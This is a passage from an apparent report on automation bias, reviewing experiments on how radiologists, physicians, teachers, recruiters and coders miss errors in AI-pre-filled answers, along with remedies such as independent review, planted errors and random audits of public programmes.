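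Accuracy varies a lot between settings too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, found a pooled average accuracy of 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A new programme could expect between 0.73 and 0.96, and neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread. The review concludes that programmes should test the software locally, and that the evidence doesn't support replacing radiologists with it.

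MASAI took place only in Sweden, which recalls few women by international standards. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that it used one AI system, one type of machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A second large trial, now starting in England, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Interval cancers take about two more years to appear after that, so results on missed cancers are unlikely before the end of the decade, by which time the software will have changed.

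## Experiments: reviewers who are shown a pre-filled answer

Experimenters have planted wrong answers to see whether pilots, radiologists, teachers, physicians and online workers would catch them, which nobody did in the screening trials. Some of the experimenters' results can replace the 60% catch rate assumed in the running example.

### Anchoring, saving effort and overlooking omissions

Suppose the software proposes paying 900 on a claim that is worth 600. One reviewer may work through the file but start from 900 and stop adjusting too soon, perhaps at 750, which is called *anchoring*. Another may accept 900 without opening the receipts, to save effort. A third may check every line of the proposed calculation and still reach the wrong amount, because the proposal omits the 300 that another insurer has already paid.

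To distinguish between anchoring, saving effort and overlooking omissions, an experimenter has to vary or record something besides the final answer. If reviewers are anchoring, showing them different proposed figures for the same file will shift their answers, even among those who opened the receipts, and many answers will fall between the proposed figure and the right one. If they are saving effort, they will accept more wrong answers when correcting takes more work, and a log will show that they never opened some documents. If they are overlooking omissions, they will catch fewer missing facts than equally serious errors stated in the answer.

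Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make a related distinction between *weak* and *strong* automation bias. It is weak when a person follows the machine without looking at available evidence against it, and strong when the person has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Telling the two apart requires a record of what the person looked at. They also argue that an error isn't automation bias if no contrary evidence was available, or if the workload made checking impossible. An office that allows twenty seconds a file has a staffing problem that warning reviewers about bias won't solve.

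Researchers disagree about whether people follow wrong advice mainly out of laziness or trust. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that believing computers are superior was only weakly related to following their wrong advice. Such beliefs had strongly predicted compliance in the team's earlier work, but those participants could see all the relevant data at a glance. As Jovchevski and colleagues report, Skitka's team concluded that effort matters more when information is hard to get. That is probably true of the information in most approval files, since the deciding fact may be on page 14 of an attachment.

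Counting cases of automation bias requires a comparison group. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. Mosier and colleagues had a better comparison in 1992. In their simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, but so did 25% of those with a traditional checklist. About a third of the wrong shutdowns with the automated checklist would probably have happened without it.

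### How far a wrong suggestion moves experts

Sánchez considers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate in medicine. The experiment had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

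*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | With AI |
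|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so the drop combines the harm from the wrong ones with any help from the correct ones. The brain-scan figures isolate the harm, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings. A larger study could easily fail to reproduce the finding that very experienced readers didn't change at all.

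Experience protected readers in both experiments, but in a later study by Mosier's team, experienced pilots were more likely to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. Perhaps experience helps people judge a mark they can see more than it helps them notice that one is missing.

### Whether it matters that the answer comes from a machine

People may defer to any earlier answer, whoever wrote it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this by changing only the stated source of a mark. 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and were told at random that a colleague or an algorithm had given the mark. It was always wrong by three points, as the work deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a checklist showing which of the student's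 five answers were correct. They then gave their own mark.

When teachers were shown the harsh mark, their own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the harsh one came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. This difference of 0.20 points (14%) rises to 0.30 points (22%) after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. With the lenient mark, the averages were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

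The label seems to matter less than the mark. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place, and with the lenient mark they left almost two thirds. This fits anchoring on the number 5, but every teacher saw a 5, so we don't know what they would have given without it. The average also can't show whether most teachers corrected about half the error or half of them corrected none of it.

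Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result mainly to perceived competence, saying that teachers who thought the grader was competent were more likely to leave its low mark unchanged. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated competence after giving their marks, and on average they rated the human grader as more competent than the algorithm in both versions, which should have made them defer to the human.

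In an approval office, the equivalent of a harsh mark is a proposed refusal or reduced payment. If reviewers treat proposals as these teachers did, they will let the software's unjustified refusals stand somewhat more often than a colleague's. This supports the Canadian immigration department's rule that its tools may not recommend refusal to an officer.

### When no single answer is wrong

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied hiring decisions in which either choice was defensible. They recruited 528 people online in the United States and gave them four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone paying attention had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the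 other. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI.

For high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates 49% of the time when they saw no recommendations. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. The researchers also simulated a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked similar CVs. In that condition, the AI favoured white candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor largely followed them.

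The lead author, Kyra Wilson, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious. But participants followed even the most extreme bias about nine times in ten. Each participant saw that bias in only one round, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

When candidates are equally good, following the recommendation ignores no evidence, so the 90% doesn't measure how often people miss errors, and under Jovchevski's definition the behavior may not be automation bias at all. The participants also weren't professional recruiters, and the round without recommendations always came first. But the experiment does show that a recommendation can decide nearly every close call. If an office's software is biased against one group in borderline cases, its reviewers will probably pass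 the bias on. An auditor who opens the files one at a time will find each decision reasonable, and could detect the bias only by comparing outcomes between groups.

### The effort of correcting

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people accept wrong answers to save work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly read from companies' tables of greenhouse-gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, and they scored each person on the last seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

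Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for age, sex and other characteristics. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%.

That trade-off would be different in an office where most pre-filled answers are right. Of the 2,000 reviewed cases in the running example, 1,800 have a correct pre-filled answer. If extra typing lowered the catch rate by ten percentage points, reviewers would miss 20 more errors. If the share of correct answers they wrongly change also fell by 1.1 points, they would introduce 20 fewer. The total would stay the same, but if the pre-filled answers are mostly approvals, the office would have more false approvals and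 fewer false refusals.

The kind of error affected how many errors participants caught far more than the typing did. Participants caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The simple average across the four error types is about 67%, not far from the 60% in the running example.

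This spread is a problem for the cost rule described earlier, which uses a single catch rate. With a review cost of 10 and a loss of 1,000, review is worthwhile above an error probability of 1.2% if the likely error is a misspelt number, but only above 3.2% if reviewers must know the rules to find the error. Approval offices probably see many errors of the second kind, since software copies numbers well and a claim often depends on an exception in the policy.

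Two other changes made no clear difference. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more alert afterwards than those who saw three correct ones, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't improve accuracy. The bonus was only 0.75 pounds, and ten tables are too few to show how people behave after months of mostly correct answers.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Risk routing already approves most confident errors without review, and those that do reach a reviewer, perhaps because the case exceeds a fixed value limit, may get the least careful reading.

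### Drafts that leave something out

Some pre-filled answers are whole texts, which can leave out important information. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary-care physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, despite having strong professional reasons to catch them. The study is a better guide to reviewers of written decisions than the emissions task, but it had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so we can't tell how many of the same mistakes the physicians would have made without the drafts.

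*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026), which covers 35 studies of these drafts, reports that clinicians edit them almost every time in live use. This is consistent with the low catch rate, because a physician can shorten a draft and soften its tone without noticing that it should have told the patient to come in today. An office that counts edits as evidence of careful review would be making the same mistake as the manager who infers the catch rate from the override rate.

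### Physicians who ask a language model

Physicians might be more critical of a machine's answer when they can choose whether to look at it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases.

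Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases came with wrong advice, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the second group's average also includes physicians who never saw the errors.

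The trial is small, and because it compares wrong advice with right advice, it can't show whether physicians given wrong advice did worse than they would have done with none. It does show that a course on AI's weaknesses doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. In a follow-up with 72 physicians, warning cues beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points (the next section covers such remedies). Knowing that a system is unreliable may not help, since *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes clinicians who were told this and still followed wrong advice on chest X-rays.

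### When pre-filling still helps

Almost all of these experiments showed reviewers a much higher share of wrong answers than a working system would produce. The share was 30% in the main part of the mammogram study, 50% in the altered half of the physician trial and 57% in the scored part of the emissions task. A fair test also has to count the cases where the suggestion was right and the reviewer would have been wrong without it.

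Let *a* be the share of pre-filled answers that are right, *f* the share of those that reviewers wrongly change, *s* the catch rate, and *b* the reviewers' accuracy when they see no answer. Pre-filling improves accuracy when

*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *s* > *b*, or equivalently *a* > (*b* − *s*) / (1 − *f* − *s*).

The least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right 79.7% of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. If they would have been right 60% of the time alone (an assumed figure), suggestions help them only when the software is right more than 67% of the time. If the most experienced would have been right 75% of the time alone, the software has to be right more than 80% of the time to help them. Although good reviewers resist wrong suggestions better, right suggestions improve their accuracy less.

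In the running example, 90% of the pre-filled answers are right. Reviewers change 1.7% of the right answers and catch 60% of the wrong ones, so they end up right in 94.5% of the cases they review. Pre-filling therefore helps this office unless its reviewers would get more than 94.5% right on their own, which few people could do on difficult files. The benefit is smaller than the software's overall accuracy would suggest, because routing by risk concentrates the wrong answers in the cases that reviewers see pre-filled. The software is wrong in 2.8% of all 10,000 cases, but in 10% of those it sends to reviewers.

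Studies that include correct suggestions do find benefits. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* describes teachers who classified exam questions with help from a model that was 95% accurate. They mostly followed it, and their accuracy rose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably this refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Wrong advice pushed their accuracy below its level without AI. The mammogram and physician experiments lack this comparison with unaided work.

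Good advice doesn't always help, though. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and took 519 seconds per case, compared with 74% and 565 seconds for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A later trial on decisions about patients' care found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

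Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, based on an experiment with professional radiologists (227, according to a summary of an earlier version). Showing the radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them background information about the patient did. They gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's predictions and their own judgments as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray, so agreement between them adds little evidence if the same shadow misled both.

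The same person can give AI too little weight and still show automation bias. A radiologist who moves only halfway towards the AI's view gains too little when the AI is right and still moves towards the wrong answer when it is wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, people also under-used the AI while putting in less effort themselves. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, they under-used it mainly because they overrated their own information, and less because they distrusted the software.

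Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the radiology experiment that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a case should go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. A risk-tiered pipeline follows this advice when it auto-approves the easy cases, but not when it pre-fills the answers to the hard ones. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports similar pooled evidence that adding a human lowers the results on tasks where the AI alone is better. The Swedish screening trial is an important exception, because its radiologists saw the software's score and found more cancers, but they also had explicit instructions on how to use it.

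The gain in speed is also uncertain. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians at New York University about 20 seconds a message, but that reviewing and editing the drafts might offset this. Across the studies in the scoping review, measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt less burdened. Checking a pre-filled answer properly takes up much of the time it was meant to save.

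### Which reviewers catch more

In the emissions experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week before the task. Those with a low opinion of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. In the Greek study, the algorithm's label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, and no clear effect on the rest. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they point in the same direction.

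The sceptics' results suggest that an office shouldn't choose reviewers for their enthusiasm about the software, which is easy to do by accident when the team that championed the tool also volunteers to check it. The results are weaker evidence for staffing the review team with sceptics. Attitudes weren't assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain how they did. The emissions task also suited them because most of the scored figures were wrong. A habit of rejecting pre-filled answers does more harm when 90% of them are right.

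### Errors that escape by each route

In the running example, reviewers miss 80 of the 200 wrong pre-filled answers, and automatic approval lets through another 80 errors. If the error rate among automatic approvals were 0.5% instead of 1%, only 40 errors would get through that way, and the reviewed cases would contain twice as many missed errors as the automatically approved ones.

The next table repeats the calculation with catch rates from the experiments. The last column gives the error rate at which 8,000 automatic approvals would contain as many errors.

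| Type of error | Catch rate | Missed, out of 200 | Equivalent auto-approval error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt figure | 82% | 36 | 0.45% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | 77% | 46 | 0.6% |
| Running example | 60% | 80 | 1.0% |
| Faulty draft reply to a patient | 33% | about 133 | 1.7% |
| Figure that breaks a rule | 31% | 138 | 1.7% |

To match auto-approval at a 0.5% error rate, the reviewers would need to catch 80% of errors. In these experiments, they reached that rate only for misspelt figures. The table also leaves out the 30 errors the reviewers introduced.

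Review is still worth doing, since reviewers correct four times as many errors as they introduce. The numbers matter more for deciding where to look for the remaining errors. This office audits 160 auto-approved files a month and no reviewed ones, because it assumes a case is safe once a person has seen it. If auto-approval has an error rate of 0.5%, 40 of the audited files contain 0.2 errors on average. Forty reviewed files would contain 2.2, including the errors that reviewers introduced.

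However, those errors would be harder to recognise. An auditor who opens a reviewed file sees the software's answer and a colleague's confirmation of it. These look like two independent opinions, even though the colleague saw the software's answer first.

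## Experiments: ways to make review more independent

In an *independent review*, the reviewer decides before seeing the earlier answer, so that it can't influence the decision. Statistical agencies compared this with ordinary checking long before AI, because their staff turned millions of written responses into numerical codes and other staff had to find the mistakes.

### Checkers who saw the first answer and checkers who didn't

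Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, studied the coding of causes of death on about 9,000 American death certificates. One group of checkers saw the first coder's codes and marked those they thought were wrong. Experts coded the same certificates without seeing anyone else's codes. The experts' codes, after correction of their own slips, served as the answer key.

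By that key, the first coders had made 1,180 errors, or 4.3% of codes. The checkers found 811 (69%) of these errors and missed 369, but they also marked 357 correct codes as wrong. Because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, the checkers reported 1,168 errors, and a manager who looked only at that total would have thought the checking almost perfect.

Even 69% is probably too high, since the checkers were among the better coders and knew that someone would review their work. Harris and French cite earlier studies in which checkers who saw the first code missed 30% to 70% of errors. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which such checkers missed at least half. The agency's routine figures are also consistent with checkers missing more errors when they see the first code. With almost the same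 staff and instructions, it measured an error rate of 2.5% in 1973, when checkers saw the codes, and 3.2% in 1974, when they didn't.

Independent checkers make mistakes too. For the 1974 records, two extra people coded a tenth of the certificates from scratch, and the agency generally treated a code as correct if two of the three coders had chosen it. When the coders split two to one, an expert agreed with the majority only about 80% of the time.

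Having an expert settle only the disagreements between two coders takes less expert time, but it misses the errors that both coders make. Harris and French estimated an error rate of 3.05% by this method, compared with 4.11% when the same experts looked at every code. So roughly a quarter of the errors the experts found were in codes the two coders agreed on. A reviewer and a model that both learned from an office's past decisions may share even more errors.

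A disagreement doesn't prove that the first answer was wrong, either. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) reports cases in which a coder given the same material twice coded more than 10% of it differently the second time. If auditors in the running example disagreed with a tenth of the correct approvals, 160 independent audits would produce about 16 false alarms alongside one or two real errors. Telling them apart would be a large part of the work of independent review.

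Hiding the first answer also removes whatever help it gave. The experts in the death-certificate study got 1.26% of codes wrong when they worked alone and 0.56% when they could see two colleagues' codes. (The scoring favoured the second figure, because it relied partly on those colleagues' codes.)

### Deciding first and then seeing the software's answer

A reviewer can also record a decision before seeing the software's answer, then change the decision if it now seems wrong. This keeps the first judgment independent and still lets the reviewer use the software's help. The "safety net" alert in the German breast screening study worked this way and led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

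That is a good result from working professionals, but Eisemann and colleagues didn't compare it with showing the alert from the start. The readings also weren't fully independent, since the list of cases already showed which images the software had tagged as normal. And the study couldn't rule out that radiologists may have read less carefully because they expected an alert after a mistake.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested the opposite order. Four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and saw the marks of a first reader from the start. The first reader was at random either an AI or another radiologist. The results count each breast separately:

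| First reader's result | Readings | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Correctly marked a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The second readers caught about half the false alarms but fewer of the missed cancers, much as reviewers in other experiments overlooked omissions. Because every second reader saw the first reader's marks, the study can't show how many more errors an independent reader would have caught.

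It did test a remedy that takes almost no effort, telling the reviewer where the first answer came from. The second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, and in 13.6% when they didn't. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading from the AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague. The Greek teachers, by contrast, deferred slightly more to a harsh mark from an algorithm. The radiologists may have differed because they had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. Most of the extra corrections were of the AI's false alarms, so labelling the source may do little for errors that the software fails to flag.

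### When to show the software's answer and when to hide it

An office could also hide the answer completely in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues worked out when this makes sense for their online fact-checking task. GPT-4o, an AI model, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and about 1,500 people saw these estimates in the first stage. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved accuracy. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI.

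The most accurate policy, which follows from this curve, is to let the software decide wherever people do worse than it would alone, and let people decide the rest. Whether to show them the AI's estimate depends on the curve's shape. If accuracy rises faster and faster as the estimate moves away from the middle, as it did here, people gain more from the clear estimates than they lose from the vague ones, so it is best to show the estimate in full. If a confident estimate makes people stop checking, the curve can bend the other way, and it is better to hide some of the information.

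In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five policies. The time is the average for all statements, and statements the software decided count as zero.

| Estimate shown to people | Software decides confident cases | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Exact probability | No | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| One of three levels | No | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
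| None | Yes | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact probability | Yes | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. When people decided every case, hiding the AI's estimate lowered the score by about 3.5 points. When the software decided the high-confidence cases and people decided the rest, hiding the estimate lowered the score by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI's estimates on those remaining cases are close to guesses, so they give reviewers little information.

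This last finding supports hiding pre-filled answers only in cases where the model really is unsure. In the running example, the office sends people any case with more than a small risk, so the pre-filled answers are right 90% of the time. Hiding them would probably reduce accuracy a lot. The policy also treats all errors as equally bad, which is why it lets the software decide at 69% confidence. An office where a false approval costs a hundred times as much as a review would need a far higher threshold.

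Agarwal and colleagues also projected results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The model alone scored 86.4%. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, instead of 45.5%, and reach 86.7% accuracy. Showing people the model's estimate and letting them decide every case would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These projections assume that people would respond to a given estimate from the new model just as they did to one from the old model.

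Other settings may favour hiding more from the reviewer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the mistake radiologists made in the experiment described earlier, counting evidence twice when the AI had also used it. When the overlap in evidence is moderate, this mistake makes a weak AI harmful, so it is better to withhold its answer, but a strong enough AI still helps. Reviewers and software usually read the same file, so this overlap should be common in approval offices.

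The effect on effort can also be larger among professionals. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters judged 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Agarwal and colleagues report that more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment, while showing the estimate reduced it by about 10% in their own.

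An office that doesn't know whether pre-filled answers help its own reviewers can hide them on a random 5% of reviewed cases, or 100 a month in the running example. An expert then settles the right answers for those cases and for a similar sample with the pre-filled answer shown, so the office can compare reviewers' accuracy in the two groups. The office could also show reviewers evidence without a verdict, like the background information about patients that helped the radiologists.

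### Making reviewers think before they accept

*Forcing functions* are steps that interrupt quick acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out" and a rule that doctors must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), the best-known test with AI, found that forcing functions, which push people to think about the AI's recommendations, made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong than explanations did. But people liked and trusted these versions less, and those who enjoy demanding thinking got most of the benefit. The reviewers who most need the push may therefore gain the least from it. Too much friction can also add mental load and lower performance.

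Requiring a written reason is a mild forcing function, and its effect probably depends on whether reviewers must write one for every decision or only when they change the answer. Many forms require it only for changes, which makes accepting the easy choice. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, correcting an answer took extra typing, and people corrected less. Requiring a reason either way would even out the effort, but the experiment varied only the effort of correcting, so it can't show whether equal effort raises the catch rate. Reviewers may also start pasting in the same sentence each time.

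General warnings and training have worked poorly, as the previous section's studies of clinicians showed. Warnings next to the advice did better. Unlike a course, a warning on a particular case shows the reviewer where to look. But it requires software that can estimate when it might be wrong, so it can't help with errors the software makes with high confidence.

### Why people miss rare errors

All these remedies are also limited by the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

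*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, answer "nothing there" sooner and become less willing to say they have found something. This is a natural response to experience, because if 99 bags in 100 are harmless, a quick "nothing there" is nearly always right.

Reviewers of an accurate model are in the same position, since accepting its answer is nearly always right. Auditors of low-risk cases are worse off because they see even fewer errors. In the running example, 10% of the pre-filled answers that reviewers see are wrong, but only 1% of the files that auditors open contain an error. The catch rates in the previous section come mostly from experiments with a far higher share of wrong answers, so they are probably too high for a working office and would lead it to underestimate its errors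 if it used them to correct its audit results. However, most of the evidence on rare targets comes from image searches, and the effect may be weaker or stronger when people check a claim against a policy.

A more accurate model is still worth having, because people miss fewer targets in total when targets are rarer. At the original experiment's miss rates, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images if half the images contained a target, and three if 1% did. The number of missed targets falls only about twelvefold when targets become fifty times rarer.

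The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several failed attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Making people wait before answering didn't eliminate it, which is discouraging for forcing functions that work by delay. Showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at didn't help either. Having two people search has had mixed results.

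In another attempt to counter the effect, people had to pick the item most like a target, whether or not they thought one was present. The effect disappeared, but people also picked a suspect in every harmless image. When they then had to decide whether their suspect was real, the effect returned. An office that asks reviewers to name the weakest point in each file could have the same problem, because reviewers may name the right point and still approve the file.

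Rewards might help if they favour rare finds. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets carried the same reward, although how often a target appeared affected performance more than its reward did.

### Planting cases with known errors

The most promising remedy is to add some errors on purpose so that they are less rare. Airports already do this with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. The software is mainly meant to train screeners and measure their catch rates, but the planted images may also make screeners more alert to real threats.

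Becker and colleagues tested this idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. One image in ten contained a T. Adding 50 images with a T to every 250 ordinary ones, and showing people the answer afterwards, raised the share of ordinary targets they found. False alarms stayed very low. Each search that found nothing took about 8% longer, and the planted images took additional time.

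In further experiments, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the planted images contained more of one than the other. The more often a letter appeared in the planted images, the more the images helped students find it. Eye tracking showed that people looked more towards shapes like the planted ones, but didn't inspect more of the image. An office that plants only misspelt figures should therefore expect its reviewers to get better at noticing misspelt figures, but perhaps not claims that break a rule.

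Some evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and that these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

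The stronger reason to plant cases is to measure how many errors auditors catch. If the office in the running example adds 20 faulty files a month to its 160 audits, the auditors' workload rises by an eighth and the share of audited files with an error rises from 1% to 12%. If auditors catch half of the planted files, the office can be 95% confident after one month that the catch rate for such files is above about 30% (see the section on audit samples). After a year, with 240 results, it can be 95% confident that the rate is above about 45%.

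That figure applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. The best source of planted errors is probably real mistakes from past audits, with names and dates changed. Staff also have to make sure that approving a planted file can't trigger a payment or a prescription.

### Evidence from professionals at realistic error rates

Only independent review has been tested in a direct comparison using trained staff and real records with a low error rate, and those records were death certificates from the 1970s. Radiologists have used the safety net in a live screening programme, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, but there was no comparison group. Telling radiologists the source of an answer helped them in a test where more than a third of the women had cancer. Warnings next to the advice helped physicians on written test cases. Airports plant threats among real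 bags, but the experiments showing that planted targets improve detection used students and simple shapes.

The evidence for the policies for showing or hiding an AI's answer, and for the forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think*, comes from online participants who often saw wrong answers. An office could reasonably try these methods on a random part of its caseload before relying on them. Independent review is easiest to justify for the 160 monthly audits, where errors are rarest and the extra work is small compared with 2,000 reviews.

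## Observation: random audits in public programmes

Several governments have for years had trained reviewers audit random samples of routine decisions. Well-documented examples are Medicare (US health insurance, mainly for people over 65), the US food-assistance programme SNAP, German income tax and Canadian visitor visas. Of these, only the Canadian system clearly relies on machine learning for routine decisions, so the four are better evidence about auditing than about AI.

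| Programme | How routine cases get decided | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | Software applies fixed payment rules | A national measurement programme |
| SNAP | State staff apply eligibility rules | The same state's reviewers, then federal staff |
| German income tax | A filter flags returns (the published examples are fixed rules) | Officials in the tax office |
| Canadian visitor visas | Officers' rules and machine-learned rules approve eligibility, and an officer decides the rest | The immigration department |

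### Medicare: paying first and checking later

Medicare handles more than a billion claims a year from doctors, hospitals and suppliers who bill for each service, according to CMS, the federal agency that runs it. People review very few of them. Contractors reviewed about 1.4 million claims in 2012, well under 1%, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, as quoted by AAPC, an association of medical coders.

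CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) gives more recent figures from an audit of 44,321 billing lines for medical equipment and for services such as office visits and lab tests. Before the audit, automated checks had settled 9,752 of these lines and a person had reviewed 166. The other 34,403 had gone through with no review.

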